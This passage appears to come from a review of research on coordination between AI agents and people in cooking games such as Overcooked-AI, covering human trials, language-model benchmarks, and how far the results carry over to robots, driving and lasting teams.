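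Although the scores stayed flat, the contribution counts showed that people gradually took over more of the deliveries. The agent's policy was fixed, so this shift in roles must have started with the people. McDonald and Gonzalez, who ran the studies, think participants probably kept learning, but that this had little effect on the score because the agent could do most of the work alone.

The researchers did not measure learning separately, and they describe the studies as a proof of concept. Payment may also have affected the results, since participants earned a three-cent bonus for each dish delivered. Still, neither a trial with one game per agent nor any test with a fixed proxy could have detected this change of roles.

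### When people prefer a lower-scoring partner

In several trials, the partner people liked better was not the one they scored more with:

- In Strouse and colleagues' trial, people delivered about as many soups with the population-trained agent as with the one trained against an imitator, but they significantly preferred the second (p = .003).
- Jha and colleagues found that E3T had the highest score, but people gave significantly better ratings to the cross-environment agent that had received extra training in the test kitchen. The cross-environment agent without this extra training had the fewest collisions.
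- Wang, Chuang and colleagues' participants scored about 10 points less with Hidden-utility Self-Play than with the plain imitator, yet rated it higher for both collaboration and adaptability.

Jha and colleagues offer an explanation for their result. An agent that steps aside and follows the person's lead is pleasant to work with, but it scores less when the person's plan is poor. An agent that sticks to an efficient routine can score more, but the person has to work around it.

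A high rating for "adapting to me" may partly reflect a general liking for the agent. Jha and colleagues asked seven questions, including ones about frustration, consistency and enjoyment, and the answers were closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha was about 0.87, where values near 1 mean that the questions largely measure the same thing). A large lead in score also doesn't always bring a strong preference. Strouse and colleagues' participants delivered far more soups with Fictitious Co-Play than with the agent trained against an imitator, but their preference for it was barely significant (p = .047).

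### How far the trials can be compared

The main trials differ in size and design:

| Trial | People | Kitchens | Length of a game | Highest score | Best rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues, 2021 | 114 | 5 | 300 steps | Fictitious Co-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
| Liang and colleagues, 2024 | 80 | 2 | 1 minute | Generated partners, drawn from around the human average | Mostly generated partners |
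| Jha and colleagues, 2025 | 80 | 2 | 200 steps | E3T | Cross-environment agents |
| Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025 | 36 | 1 | 200 steps | CooT | CooT |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 73 | 2 | 200 steps | Cross-Environment Co-Play | Cross-Environment Co-Play |

Short games make the scores coarse. CooT's average of 63.5 points is about three soups, so one soup more or less changes a game's score by nearly a third. Short games also give an agent little time to adapt. The trial in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) therefore used games of 2,400 steps, or four minutes. But the games in *NestRL* (2026) lasted at most 40 steps and tested whether the team could deliver a dish in that time. Participants played two rounds of five games with each agent, so they could still get used to a partner over several games.

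Comparing games by their number of steps can mislead because the games run at different speeds. Strouse and colleagues' 300-step games lasted one minute, while the four-minute games ran at 600 steps a minute. A person in the faster game has half as long to think about each move, which gives the program a larger advantage.

The players' experience also differed between trials. Of the 25 people in the *NestRL* trial, 19 had played Overcooked before, compared with 7 of the 36 who played with CooT. An agent that is good at covering for beginners would look better in the CooT group. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 73 participants rated their own experience on a five-point scale. Each of them played with every agent, so differences in experience can't easily explain why one agent did better than another.

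Some of the claims about variety have not been tested with people. Liang and colleagues tested generated partners in six layouts, but people played in only two of them, and proxy humans were used in the other four. Strouse and colleagues confirmed with people that the earlier copies matter, but they tested the number of training runs only with a proxy human. Ruhdorfer and colleagues ran no human trial, so their results from the 100 generated kitchens come only from games between programs.

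People have played with the cross-environment and combined agents only in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, whose wall layouts were part of the training. Jha and colleagues also paired people with agents that had trained in only one layout, different from the one used in the test. Those agents could not cope with the new kitchen, and participants consistently rated them the most frustrating partners in the trial.

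## How well do language models cook together?

Trained agents spend millions of steps in a kitchen before anyone tests them, but a language model usually has no practice there. A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text, and it plays by reading a description of the kitchen and writing what its cook should do next. Researchers explain the game in a prompt, the written instructions that come with each description. For one of their agents, Goel and colleagues explain how to make two kinds of burrito and which order earns a bonus. They also tell the model that its teammate cannot communicate, so it should infer the teammate's plans from where the teammate is standing, what the teammate is holding and which stations are nearby.

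The model gets the recipe as a list of written steps, so its score depends partly on keeping its place in the list, rather than on discovering the recipe by trial and error. It usually chooses whole jobs, such as fetching a plate, and a program handles the walking. In some kitchens the cooks can send each other messages, and in others one model controls all of them.

*MindAgent* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested language models in CuisineWorld, an early text-based kitchen with 33 dishes. A single model reads the state of the whole kitchen and sends a command to every cook, and any cook can use any station. The score is the share of orders completed, averaged over five rates at which orders arrive. GPT-4 managed teams of two to four cooks after reading only simple instructions and recipes. This tested scheduling, and Gong and colleagues describe it mathematically as a single-agent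 problem, because one planner directs every cook and nobody has to guess what a partner will do.

### A recipe that only one cook knows

*Collab-Overcooked*, from 2025, gives each cook its own copy of the model and requires the two to cooperate. Alice has the ingredients, plates, chopping board and blender, Bob has the pot, oven and serving point, and they share only a counter. Only one cook is given the recipe, so it has to tell the other what to do. It can chat freely, but it must also write a formal request naming the actions it wants, such as picking up an apple and putting it on the counter.

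The benchmark has 30 tasks, five at each of six levels. The level depends on how many actions the cooks must take for each other, from 2 for a baked sweet potato to 17 for a patty made from three vegetables. A team fails a task if it takes more than one and a half times the shortest possible time.

Because most teams fail the harder tasks, the researchers also measure how far each cook got. They wrote out the shortest correct sequences of actions for every task and compare each cook's actions with them:

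score = (1 + β²) × D / (m + β² × n)

Here m is the number of actions in the correct sequence and n is the number the cook has taken. D is the number of actions in the correct sequence that the cook has completed in order, starting from the first. The researchers set β, which controls the penalty for extra actions, to 0.95. If a task has several correct sequences, the cook gets the score for the one that fits best.

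Suppose Alice has to pick up tofu, put it on the board, cut it, pick up the pieces and put them on the counter. She gets the first three actions right, then picks up an egg and puts that on the counter instead:

| Actions taken | Correct cook: D | Correct cook: score | Cook with the egg: D | Cook with the egg: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.74 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.88 | 3 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.60 |

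Alice would score 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of how closely two texts match, because her last action has the same wording as the correct one. The benchmark's score gives her no credit for that action, since she put down the wrong thing. It also penalises unnecessary actions, so she would have scored 0.84 if she had done all five actions correctly but added two pointless ones.

The researchers average the two cooks' final scores to measure the team's progress, and they use changes in the score to judge cooperation. For example, asking for the tofu pieces at the right moment would raise Alice's score by 0.14, so that request counts as correct, while asking for the egg would lower it by 0.08 and counts as wrong. "Initiating capability" is the share of the necessary requests that a model gets right, and "responding capability" is the share of correct responses.

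The best models did well on easy tasks and almost always failed the hardest:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions needed for each other | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| GPT-4o: success | 94% | 86% | 68% | 34% | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o: progress | 86% | 85% | 77% | 44% | 29% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3: success | 88% | 76% | 56% | 22% | 4% | 6% |

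GPT-4o attempted each task ten times. It succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts (94%) at the lowest level and 2 of 50 (4%) at the highest. Five pairs of people with the same information were nearly perfect at every level.

All ten models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. A newer model, Qwen3.5-35B, has since cooked the same recipes and delivered a dish in nearly every game, but in a much easier kitchen. Both cooks knew the recipe and could reach every station, and they had 50 steps. Because the kitchen was easier, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

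### One model in charge of both cooks

*DUOCOOK* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in 20 kitchens based on levels of the video game. Some kitchens have shared chopping boards or pots, some have moving floors or counters, and three confine each cook to its own area. The model is given an overhead image of the kitchen with a labelled grid, and it chooses an operation and a square. To chop, for example, it has to find a chopping board in the image, because the text doesn't give the board's location.

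Each kitchen presents four orders in 4,000 simulation steps. For comparison, Jiao and colleagues wrote a script that chooses jobs using a fixed list of priorities. The script reads the location of every station directly from the simulator and has information on which operations are possible.

| Controller | Orders completed, of 80 | Share | Kitchens with a correct delivery, of 20 | Valid commands |
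|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 35.0% | 18 | 85% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 23 | 28.8% | 16 | 76% |
| Script | 17 | 21.3% | 14 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10 | 12.5% | 8 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 8.8% | 5 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 6 | 7.5% | 6 | 50% |

No model completed all four orders in any kitchen, and 47 of the 100 games ended without a correct delivery. The models ran at a low reasoning setting and played each kitchen once, so these are not their best possible scores. Small differences in the ranking could also be due to chance.

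Beating the script is a modest achievement, because the script has perfect perception but plans poorly and gives passing items over a counter the lowest priority. In the three kitchens where the cooks have to pass items, it completed 8% of the orders and GPT-6 Astra completed 58%. The script's results show that a controller can fill orders within the time limit in at least 14 of the kitchens. At least one model made a delivery in each of the other six.

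In DuoCook, the same model controls both cooks, so the game does not test decentralised coordination. The model decides separately for each cook, but each time it reads the other cook's current action, destination and claimed stations. The game engine finds the routes and pauses the simulation while the model thinks, so the model loses no game time by answering slowly. A high score would show that a model can understand the state of a kitchen and schedule two workers, but not that either cook could work with a partner whose plans it didn't know.

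### Why identical cooks collide

Suppose instead that two copies of a model each control one cook, choose actions at the same moment and cannot talk. Both see a free chopping board, reason that chopping is the most useful thing to do, and go to the board. After they collide, they reason alike again. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this the "symmetry trap" in *Theory of Scene*. Whatever makes the copies act differently can also separate them when a job needs both.

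DivvyBench tests coordination without the cooking. Two agents see the same eight targets, such as coloured balls, and have ten steps to collect them all. On each step, both agents choose a target at the same time. They collect a light ball only if exactly one of them chooses it, and a heavy ball only if both do.

One can calculate how often two such agents will split up by chance. Let pₖ be the probability that an agent chooses target k, out of K targets, and suppose that it is the same for both agents. They choose independently, so they both pick target k with probability pₖ². The probability that they pick the same target is therefore

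P(same) = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K².

The probabilities add up to 1, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K)² ≤ K × (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²).

So P(same) is at least 1/K, and

P(different) ≤ 1 − 1/K.

The agents reach this limit only if they choose every target equally often. With eight targets, they then choose different ones 7/8 of the time. If they both choose the red ball with probability 0.7 and the other seven targets with equal probability, they choose different targets only about half the time. No model or prompt can exceed the limit while the two agents share one set of probabilities.

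Two agents that never collide need four steps to collect eight light balls. If both choose balls using the same probabilities, the chance of such a run is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. Two agents that choose at random among the remaining balls need 5.7 steps on average and finish within ten steps about 98% of the time, so the low chance of a perfect run doesn't explain why teams miss the ten-step limit. Language models do worse because their choices are far from random and both agents keep favoring the same ball. Random choice would work badly with heavy balls, though, because two random agents would need 36 steps on average to collect eight.

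Yuan and colleagues ran most of their tests with Qwen3.5-35B. They compared a simple method called ReAct, in which each agent reasons about the scene and takes the most useful action, with one in which each agent predicts its partner's next move and responds to it. These are the shares of games in which the team collected everything:

| Method | Light balls or similar targets | Heavy balls or similar targets | Four of each |
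|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predicting the partner | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Prediction has limited benefit because both agents do it. If each predicts that the other will take the red ball, both may switch to the blue one. With light targets, the agents predicted their partner's choice correctly only about 30% of the time, even after seeing its earlier moves. With heavy targets, they were right more than 90% of the time, but ReAct already did well with those without prediction.

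### Dividing the work from the scene

Theory of Scene, the remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, is a set of instructions added to the prompt. It requires no training and no prediction of the partner. Each agent has a public role, such as Leader or Follower, and works through these steps:

1. Decide whether the roles already divide the work or whether both agents could do the same jobs.
2. Decide what each job requires: both agents at once, exactly one agent, or several stages in order.
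3. Put the jobs in an order that the partner can also work out, such as the order in the list.
4. Apply a rule. Both agents go to the first job that needs two, they split the single-agent jobs by role, and each takes its own stages of a job done in sequence.

The role matters because it is the only difference between the copies. With identical descriptions and no randomness in their choices, the agents finished 0.7% of the games with light targets, even with the new instructions. Adding the labels Leader and Follower raised this to 100%. But agents that had the labels without the instructions finished none of these games in the tabletop version.

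The instructions could themselves be a convention, because both agents receive them. Yuan and colleagues tested this by giving the instructions to only one agent while its partner used ReAct. The pair still succeeded in 97% of games on average, but with light targets they wasted 36% of their steps, more than twice as many as when both agents had the instructions. The method depends on the agents finding the same order in the scene, so success also fell when they saw the targets in different orders, to between 81% and 83% in games with both kinds of target.

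The researchers then used the easier version of *Collab-Overcooked* described above, with all messages removed and the cooks labelled Chef and Assistant. Nearly every game produced at least one dish whichever method the cooks used, so success rates no longer separated the methods. Yuan and colleagues counted dishes instead. At each of the six levels, they divided a method's average by ReAct's, and then averaged the six results:

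| Method | Dishes per game | Relative to ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 2.41 | 1.00 |
| Predicting the partner | 3.09 | 1.41 |
| Testing hypotheses about the partner's strategy | 3.13 | 1.49 |
| Theory of Scene | 3.67 | 1.67 |

The figure of 1.67 therefore means 67% more dishes than ReAct at a typical level. The lead over the best rival is small (95% interval 0.02 to 0.36), and at the hardest level Theory of Scene made no more dishes than plain prediction.

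When Yuan and colleagues added the questions about roles and jobs to the prediction method, its cooking score rose from 1.41 to 1.66, almost equal to Theory of Scene's. In DivvyBench, prediction still scored well below Theory of Scene with the same addition. A recipe already puts the jobs in order, so two cooks with different roles may need little more than a reminder to consider who should do what.

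The results also include no score for a lone cook, so they don't show how many of the 3.67 dishes came from working together.

### Partners that are not copies

Pairing identical agents is an extreme case. In DivvyBench, every method compared with Theory of Scene did better when the partner ran on Gemma-4-26B, a model from a different family. The average success rate for predicting the partner rose from 71% to 84% of games, making it the second-best method after Theory of Scene.

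*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts how deeply it reasons about its partner. An agent at depth 0 ignores its partner's reasoning, an agent at depth 1 expects a partner at depth 0, and so on. The adaptive agent estimates its partner's depth from the partner's moves and responds to that estimate. It treated a simple planner and an agent from population-based training as depth 0 most of the time, which makes sense because neither reasons about its partner's thoughts. It coordinated better with them than fixed-depth agents did.

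Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, compared language models with trained agents in the five original Overcooked-AI layouts. All of them played with unfamiliar programs. ProAgent is a widely used design in which a language model infers its partner's intention and picks a job to complement it. The new method instead has the model write a program before the game, with one set of if-then rules to predict the partner and another to choose a job. The model reads reports of practice games and rewrites the rules that caused trouble. These are the average scores over both starting positions:

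| Layout | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | ProAgent | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 173 | 154 | 170 | 181 |
| Coordination Ring | 137 | 147 | 147 | 164 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 86 | 107 | 117 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 156 | 169 | 243 | 257 |
| Forced Coordination | 38 | 41 | 45 | 49 |

The language-model agents did much better in Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages. Part of their advantage may come from automatic navigation, since agents trained by methods such as Fictitious Co-Play normally choose every step. All the scores in Cramped Room are below the 200 points that one efficient cook can earn alone in a game of the usual 400 steps.

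Writing the rules in advance also reduces delay. A model that has to run before every job is too slow for a live game unless the game is paused each time. Zhang and colleagues report that their method cut the delay during play by 97%. Its average score was about 8% higher than ProAgent's.

*CollabBench* (2026) varies the partner's personality. The researchers started from the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists use to describe people, and had several language models play as characters based on them. They grouped the resulting behaviour into profiles, such as players who hesitate or avoid communication, and kept those that produced consistent reasoning and actions. In the tests, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 plays the partner, with 15 profiles in each of five kitchens, and the cooks can send messages.

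Scores fell by 23.1% when these varied partners replaced standard ones. The average scores over both starting positions were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2, given the partner's profile and the judging criteria | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 137 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 125 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training with varied partners | 101 |

Knowing the partner's profile hardly helped GPT-5.2. Much of the 23% drop may therefore come from partners who are worse cooks, as with Carroll and colleagues' proxy human, although the model may instead have been unable to use the profile well. The gain from training is clearer, but the small model practised in the same five kitchens used for the test.

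*CollabBench* also rates each model for helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy. In the cooking game, DeepSeek-V3.1 got higher ratings than GPT-5.2 in five of the six comparisons. But DeepSeek-V3.1 was also the judge and the partner, so the ratings may favour its own style. In a study with 15 people, participants found the researchers' trained model more helpful and empathetic than the untrained one, but that study used a household task instead of cooking.

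### Which ability fails?

A team of language models can fail because it misreads the kitchen, loses track of the recipe, asks for the wrong thing or chooses the same job twice. The tests differ in which of these failures they allow:

| Test | What the model receives | Who controls the cooks | Can the cooks send messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuisineWorld | Text | One model for all | Not needed |
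| *Collab-Overcooked* | Text | One copy each | Yes |
| DuoCook | Image and text | One model, deciding separately for each | No, but they can share notes |
| DivvyBench | Text | One copy each | No |
| *CollabBench* kitchen | Text | The tested model and a simulated partner | Yes |

**Perception.** Only DuoCook requires a model to find things in a picture. Between 15% and 50% of the models' commands named a wrong square or an impossible operation. Misreading the image could explain many failures, but a model can also choose an impossible operation because it misunderstands the rules. Claude Opus 5 gave more valid commands than Qwen3.8-27B but completed fewer orders, so giving valid commands is not enough to do well. Jiao and colleagues did not run the models without images, and they acknowledge that they have not measured how much vision contributes.

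The cooks in *Collab-Overcooked* work from text, so their failures can't be visual. The researchers took situations from the middle of games and tested whether four models could make the right request. The models did well on the first action that Alice, one of the cooks, had to perform. They did worse on later actions, often requesting something too early or something already done. Breaking the recipe into single actions helped but didn't eliminate the decline, which largely disappeared when the researchers moved the required action to the top of the written recipe. This suggests that the models could ask for help but failed to track which step they had reached.

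**Communication.** Most of the larger models in *Collab-Overcooked* were better at responding to requests than at making them. A cook that has lost track of the recipe will ask for the wrong thing, so the measure of asking also reflects planning. In DuoCook, a shared notebook for the two cooks made no reliable difference. GPT-6 Astra completed 31 orders without it and 28 with it, while Muse Spark 1.3 completed 19 without it and 23 with it. The same model wrote and read the notes, so they were limited evidence about communication.

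DivvyBench gives the clearest evidence about coordination because agents don't have to follow a recipe or move around a kitchen. One agent could collect eight light balls in eight steps, so two agents that fail to do it in ten do worse than one would alone. ReAct teams failed in this way in 59% of their games with light targets. The failure rate varies between models, and GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 93% of these games with the same method, so avoiding collisions doesn't always require a special remedy.

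Yuan and colleagues tested fairly small models with extended reasoning turned off, but Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that frontier models also struggle in deliberately simple coordination tests. They attribute this largely to models misunderstanding the problem and reasoning poorly about what their partner believes. Yuan and colleagues instead think agents should rely less on predicting each other. Both could be right, since better reasoning about a partner should include noticing that the partner is reasoning in the same way.

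In the kitchen itself, the difficulty seems to come from uncertainty about who does which job. When Yuan and colleagues removed the question about roles from their instructions, output relative to ReAct fell from 1.67 to 1.45. Removing the question about what each job requires lowered it only to 1.61, probably because the recipe already includes that information.

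## How far do results carry over to real collaboration?

An agent that cooks well on screen might still fail beside a person at a real stove, in a different job, or in a team that stays together for months. Each of these settings needs its own evidence, because trained agents often fail even when researchers change only the walls of the game's kitchen. A physical kitchen adds moving bodies, imperfect sensors and the risk of injury. Other jobs can make partners depend on each other in ways that cooking does not, or give them conflicting goals. A lasting team has to build trust and recover from mistakes.

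### From a grid to a room

A blocked move in Overcooked-AI costs a cook one step, and so does waiting. This makes it cheap to push ahead. Suppose a cook wants to enter a square that its partner will try to enter at the same moment with probability p. If the cook waits, the team loses one step. If both go ahead, neither moves and the team loses two. Going ahead therefore costs 2p steps on average, which is less than waiting whenever p is below one half. If contact also did harm equivalent to C lost steps, the average cost would be

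p × (2 + C),

and going ahead would be better only if p were below 1 / (2 + C). With C at 98, that is 1%.

The self-play agents of 2019 wasted only a few steps when they kept walking into people in Coordination Ring, but a robot that walked into someone carrying hot soup could burn them.

The grid also removes most of the uncertainty in moving and sensing. Each cook occupies one square, picking up an onion always works, and the program has the exact position of every object. A robot has to estimate positions from its sensors, needs time to stop, and can drop things. *Moving Out* (2025) addresses part of this gap with a simulated environment in which agents must respect physical constraints. Its method prepares agents for small variations in a partner's behaviour and uses a learned model to predict the result of each possible action. The paper also tests the method with people, but in simulation,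 where mistakes can't injure anyone.

In this field, the "robot" in a paper's title is often a game character. In *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), it is a chef in Overcooked-AI. *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) and *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024) use the same simulation. In *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022) identified strategies in recordings of human pairs, trained a policy for each, and combined the policies to adapt to new partners. Their agent did better than earlier learning methods in an online study with 125 people. Studies like these can test a model of human behaviour, but not a physical robot's movement or sensing.

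Tests on physical robots seem to be rare. The closest examples are two demonstrations by Ghose and colleagues, in which one of the researchers acted as the partner. *ARROCH* (2021) describes a more thorough test, though not in a kitchen. Robots made deliveries while a person did a jigsaw puzzle and opened doors for them, using an augmented-reality display to keep track of the robots. The researchers ran the same tasks in simulation and then with real robots and people. In the physical trials, teams finished sooner with the augmented-reality display than with a conventional one.

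### What the other person can see

People in a real kitchen can't see behind them. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (Hsu, Defranco and colleagues, 2025) adapts Overcooked-AI to study this limit. In a kitchen where the team cooks steak, a person busy chopping may not notice that the robot has already washed a plate. The robot estimates what the person has seen, and sometimes waits or takes a longer route so that the person notices what it is carrying.

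Twenty-seven people played with this robot and with another that assumed they could see everything. The screen was black outside their field of view. In a ∩-shaped kitchen, people had a more accurate picture of the kitchen with the first robot (p = .015) and interrupted their own jobs less often (p = .012). In a kitchen with a central island, neither difference was significant. Hsu and colleagues think this is because people could easily see the whole room there, for example whenever they delivered a dish.

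The researchers also built the kitchen in virtual reality, where the limits on sight arise naturally. Only experts tried it, and they followed set rules for choosing jobs. The researchers describe the robot's behaviour but give no performance figures.

### From cooking to other shared work

Staying visible can help in a kitchen and be a nuisance elsewhere. Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *In View or Out of View?*, designed a filter that adjusts a robot's ordinary choices to keep it either inside or outside a person's estimated field of view. They tested it in a steak kitchen and on a simulated highway, where the "robots" were the surrounding cars. Twelve people tried every version, with a view only 30 or 60 degrees wide:

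| | Ordinary robot | Stays out of view | Stays in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking: jobs completed per person | 3.17 | 5.67 | 11.75 |
| Cooking: dishes delivered by all 12 people | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Driving: collisions per person | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| Driving: metres covered per person | 1,779 | 1,855 | 1,733 |

The cooking effect is large, but the interface probably contributed to it. Participants chose jobs from a menu, and the option to look for an item was available only after they had seen the robot carry it. The driving differences are small, with 15, 14 and 17 collisions in total. The evidence is stronger with simulated drivers, where staying out of view cut collisions in one type of traffic from 4.03 to 2.62 per session. The other cars also shared no goal with the driver, so the two settings differ in more than the activity. Still, a designer who applied "stay visible" from the cooking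 game to driving would probably make the driving worse.

The ranking of two methods can reverse even between cooking games. When Fu and colleagues used simulated people with limited sight, a robot based on Bayesian Delegation delivered 0.69 dishes per game, while a greedy robot that ignored its partner delivered 1.16. In Wang and colleagues' kitchens, where all agents could see everything, Bayesian Delegation did far better than Greedy. The two studies also used different programs and recipes, so limited sight may not be the only reason for the reversal.

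Partners in other work can also depend on each other in different ways. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023) describes a scale of interdependence that starts with working separately, moves to passing work in one direction and then back and forth, and ends with diagnosing and solving a problem together. Asymmetric Advantages is close to the bottom of this scale, because each cook can make soup alone. Forced Coordination mainly requires passing things in one direction. A repair team may spend most of its time diagnosing problems, which cooks with a known recipe rarely have to do.

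The cooks cannot disagree about what they want, because they all receive the same reward. In some kitchens the orders change during a game, but the cooks never have to negotiate the change. Asiala and colleagues wanted a testbed in which individual goals could conflict with team goals.

Cooking games with a shared reward also can't show how unequal stakes affect coordination. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and both want to cross first. Each starts with 50 points and loses some for changing speed, and the first across gains 50. A collision resets both scores to zero, then deducts 100 points from the driver and 150 from the pedestrian. In 3,456 crossings by 96 people, the car tended to go first even when neither side had a better starting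 position. The pedestrian had more to lose, which gave the players a reason to settle on that order that two cooks with one score don't have.

The researchers also replaced one player with language models, testing five, and used recordings for the other player. Telling the models to infer the other player's intention first did not significantly reduce the estimated risk of collision, though it had helped in turn-based games. Telling them to avoid risk made them too cautious. They did better with principles drawn from successful human crossings: make the outcome clear early, let one side claim priority while the other yields, and respect whoever has the advantage. In live games with people, an agent trained on these principles scored nearly four times as much as the baseline and 43% more than pairs of people.

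### Do kitchen rankings predict other rankings?

Language-model agents had similar problems in 2026 benchmarks that don't involve cooking. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* uses a survival world where agents explore, build and fight. On its hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for basic tasks and 4.2% of the reward for coordination, while Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% and 17.5%. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents tasks in an online role-playing game, and the best of their four main models completed 52% of them. Agents duplicated each other's work, failed to pass on information and lost track of shared plans, much as language models did in DivvyBench and *Collab-Overcooked*.

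A shared finding like this doesn't establish that kitchen scores predict other scores, because two tests can both show that models struggle to divide work yet rank the models in opposite orders. To find out, researchers would have to run the same agents in both settings and compare the rankings, as *ZSC-Eval* did with simulated partners and people. The main results of these benchmarks include no such comparison, and readers can't always make one from the published scores. DuoCook, for example, has no models in common with *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models on 897 simulated household tasks.

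*CoCoBench* does show how much rankings can change between kinds of teamwork. Each task tests one of four skills, and in the main comparison one model plans for all the agents. These are the success rates of four of the models:

| Model | Dividing chores | Keeping the right order | Sharing one tool | Handing things over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 57.3% | 90.2% | 96.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 85.7% |
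| Kimi-K2.6 | 71.6% | 3.6% | 93.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.0% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between success rates is 0.97 for sharing a tool and handing things over, but −0.48 for dividing chores and handing things over. With so few models, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to expect a model that is good at handovers to be good at dividing chores. A ranking from Forced Coordination, which depends on handovers, might therefore carry over to a delivery relay but not to tidying a house.

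Chen and colleagues checked whether the four skill scores measure different things by correlating them across the games of one model, GPT-5.6-sol. The correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.16. Because they come from one model, they don't show whether a model that ranks high on one skill will rank high on another.

Rankings also depend on how researchers organise the team. In *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five agents had to find a meeting time without revealing their full calendars. In free conversation, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded in 22.5% of cases and Qwen-Plus in 13.5%. When the agents kept structured records and followed set stages of proposing and voting, the figures rose to 63% and 63.5%. The procedure mattered much more than the choice between these two models, so a ranking of models in a cooking game may not hold under a different procedure, even for the same task.

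### From a few minutes to a lasting team

Most people in the cooking trials knew each artificial partner for only a few minutes, so their ratings are mostly first impressions. Even in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, where games lasted four minutes, each participant played only one game with each of three agents, then answered questions about trust, teamwork and satisfaction. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people played 20 games in all, with four agents in two kitchens.

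First impressions may not predict how well a longer partnership works. Fu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that trust builds gradually, and evidence that novices benefit from slow, steady information while experts prefer to be left to their own plan. A robot that keeps showing people what it is carrying might therefore be helpful on the first day but irritating after a month. Researchers would have to follow the same pairs over time to find out.

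Mistakes are also easy to fix in cooking games. The ingredients never run out, a wrong soup lowers the final score by at most 20 points in the kitchens described here, and the next game starts from scratch. Nobody has to explain what went wrong or decide whether to trust the partner with the same job again. An agent with a fixed policy can repeat a mistake in every game and still have a good average score, but a real team would probably give different work to a colleague who did this.

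Larger groups are also harder to coordinate because they have more working relationships. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2, so a pair has 1, a team of four has 6, and a team of twelve has 66. Cooking studies rarely go beyond three or four cooks, and *Beyond Partner Diversity* tested teams of two and three. In *CoCoBench*, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four, although the strongest models still did well.

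That decline is modest, but one model was planning for all the agents. On a smaller set of *CoCoBench* tasks, four models averaged 48.0% with a single planner, 39.6% when the agents planned separately but could send messages, and 36.7% when they planned separately without messages. Tests with one planner may therefore underestimate how hard the work is for a large team of independent agents.

*AgentWorld* has teams of 3 to 20 agents and tasks of up to 55 rounds. Shu and colleagues traced which actions contributed to each success, and report that an average of 32% of the best model's actions did. This average counts every failed task as zero. The model completed 52% of the tasks, so about 62% of its actions contributed in the tasks it completed.

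### How a 2023 assessment rated the kitchens

Asiala and colleagues compared 11 possible testbeds for the company Sonalysts, which wanted to study teams of people and AI agents for military work. They surveyed military experts and researchers, reduced the answers to eight criteria, and gave each a weight. Two people then rated every testbed from 0 to 10 on each criterion, for a maximum weighted total of 150. The table gives both raters' scores for the two founding kitchens and for ASIST Dragon, a bomb-disposal game built on *Minecraft*:

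| Criterion | Weight | Overcooked-AI | Gym-cooking | ASIST Dragon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and performance measures | 3 | 3, 2 | 5, 3 | 9, 10 |
| Cost and speed of setting up | 3 | 5, 5 | 3, 5 | 8, 7 |
| Team size, roles and communication | 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Ease of writing new scenarios | 2 | 4, 5 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |
| Task features, such as realistic mental demands | 2 | 4, 5 | 5, 5 | 7, 6 |
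| Data processing | 1 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 7, 8 |
| Software design | 1 | 4, 5 | 5, 5 | 6, 7 |
| Ease of adding agents | 1 | 8, 6 | 8, 6 | 5, 5 |
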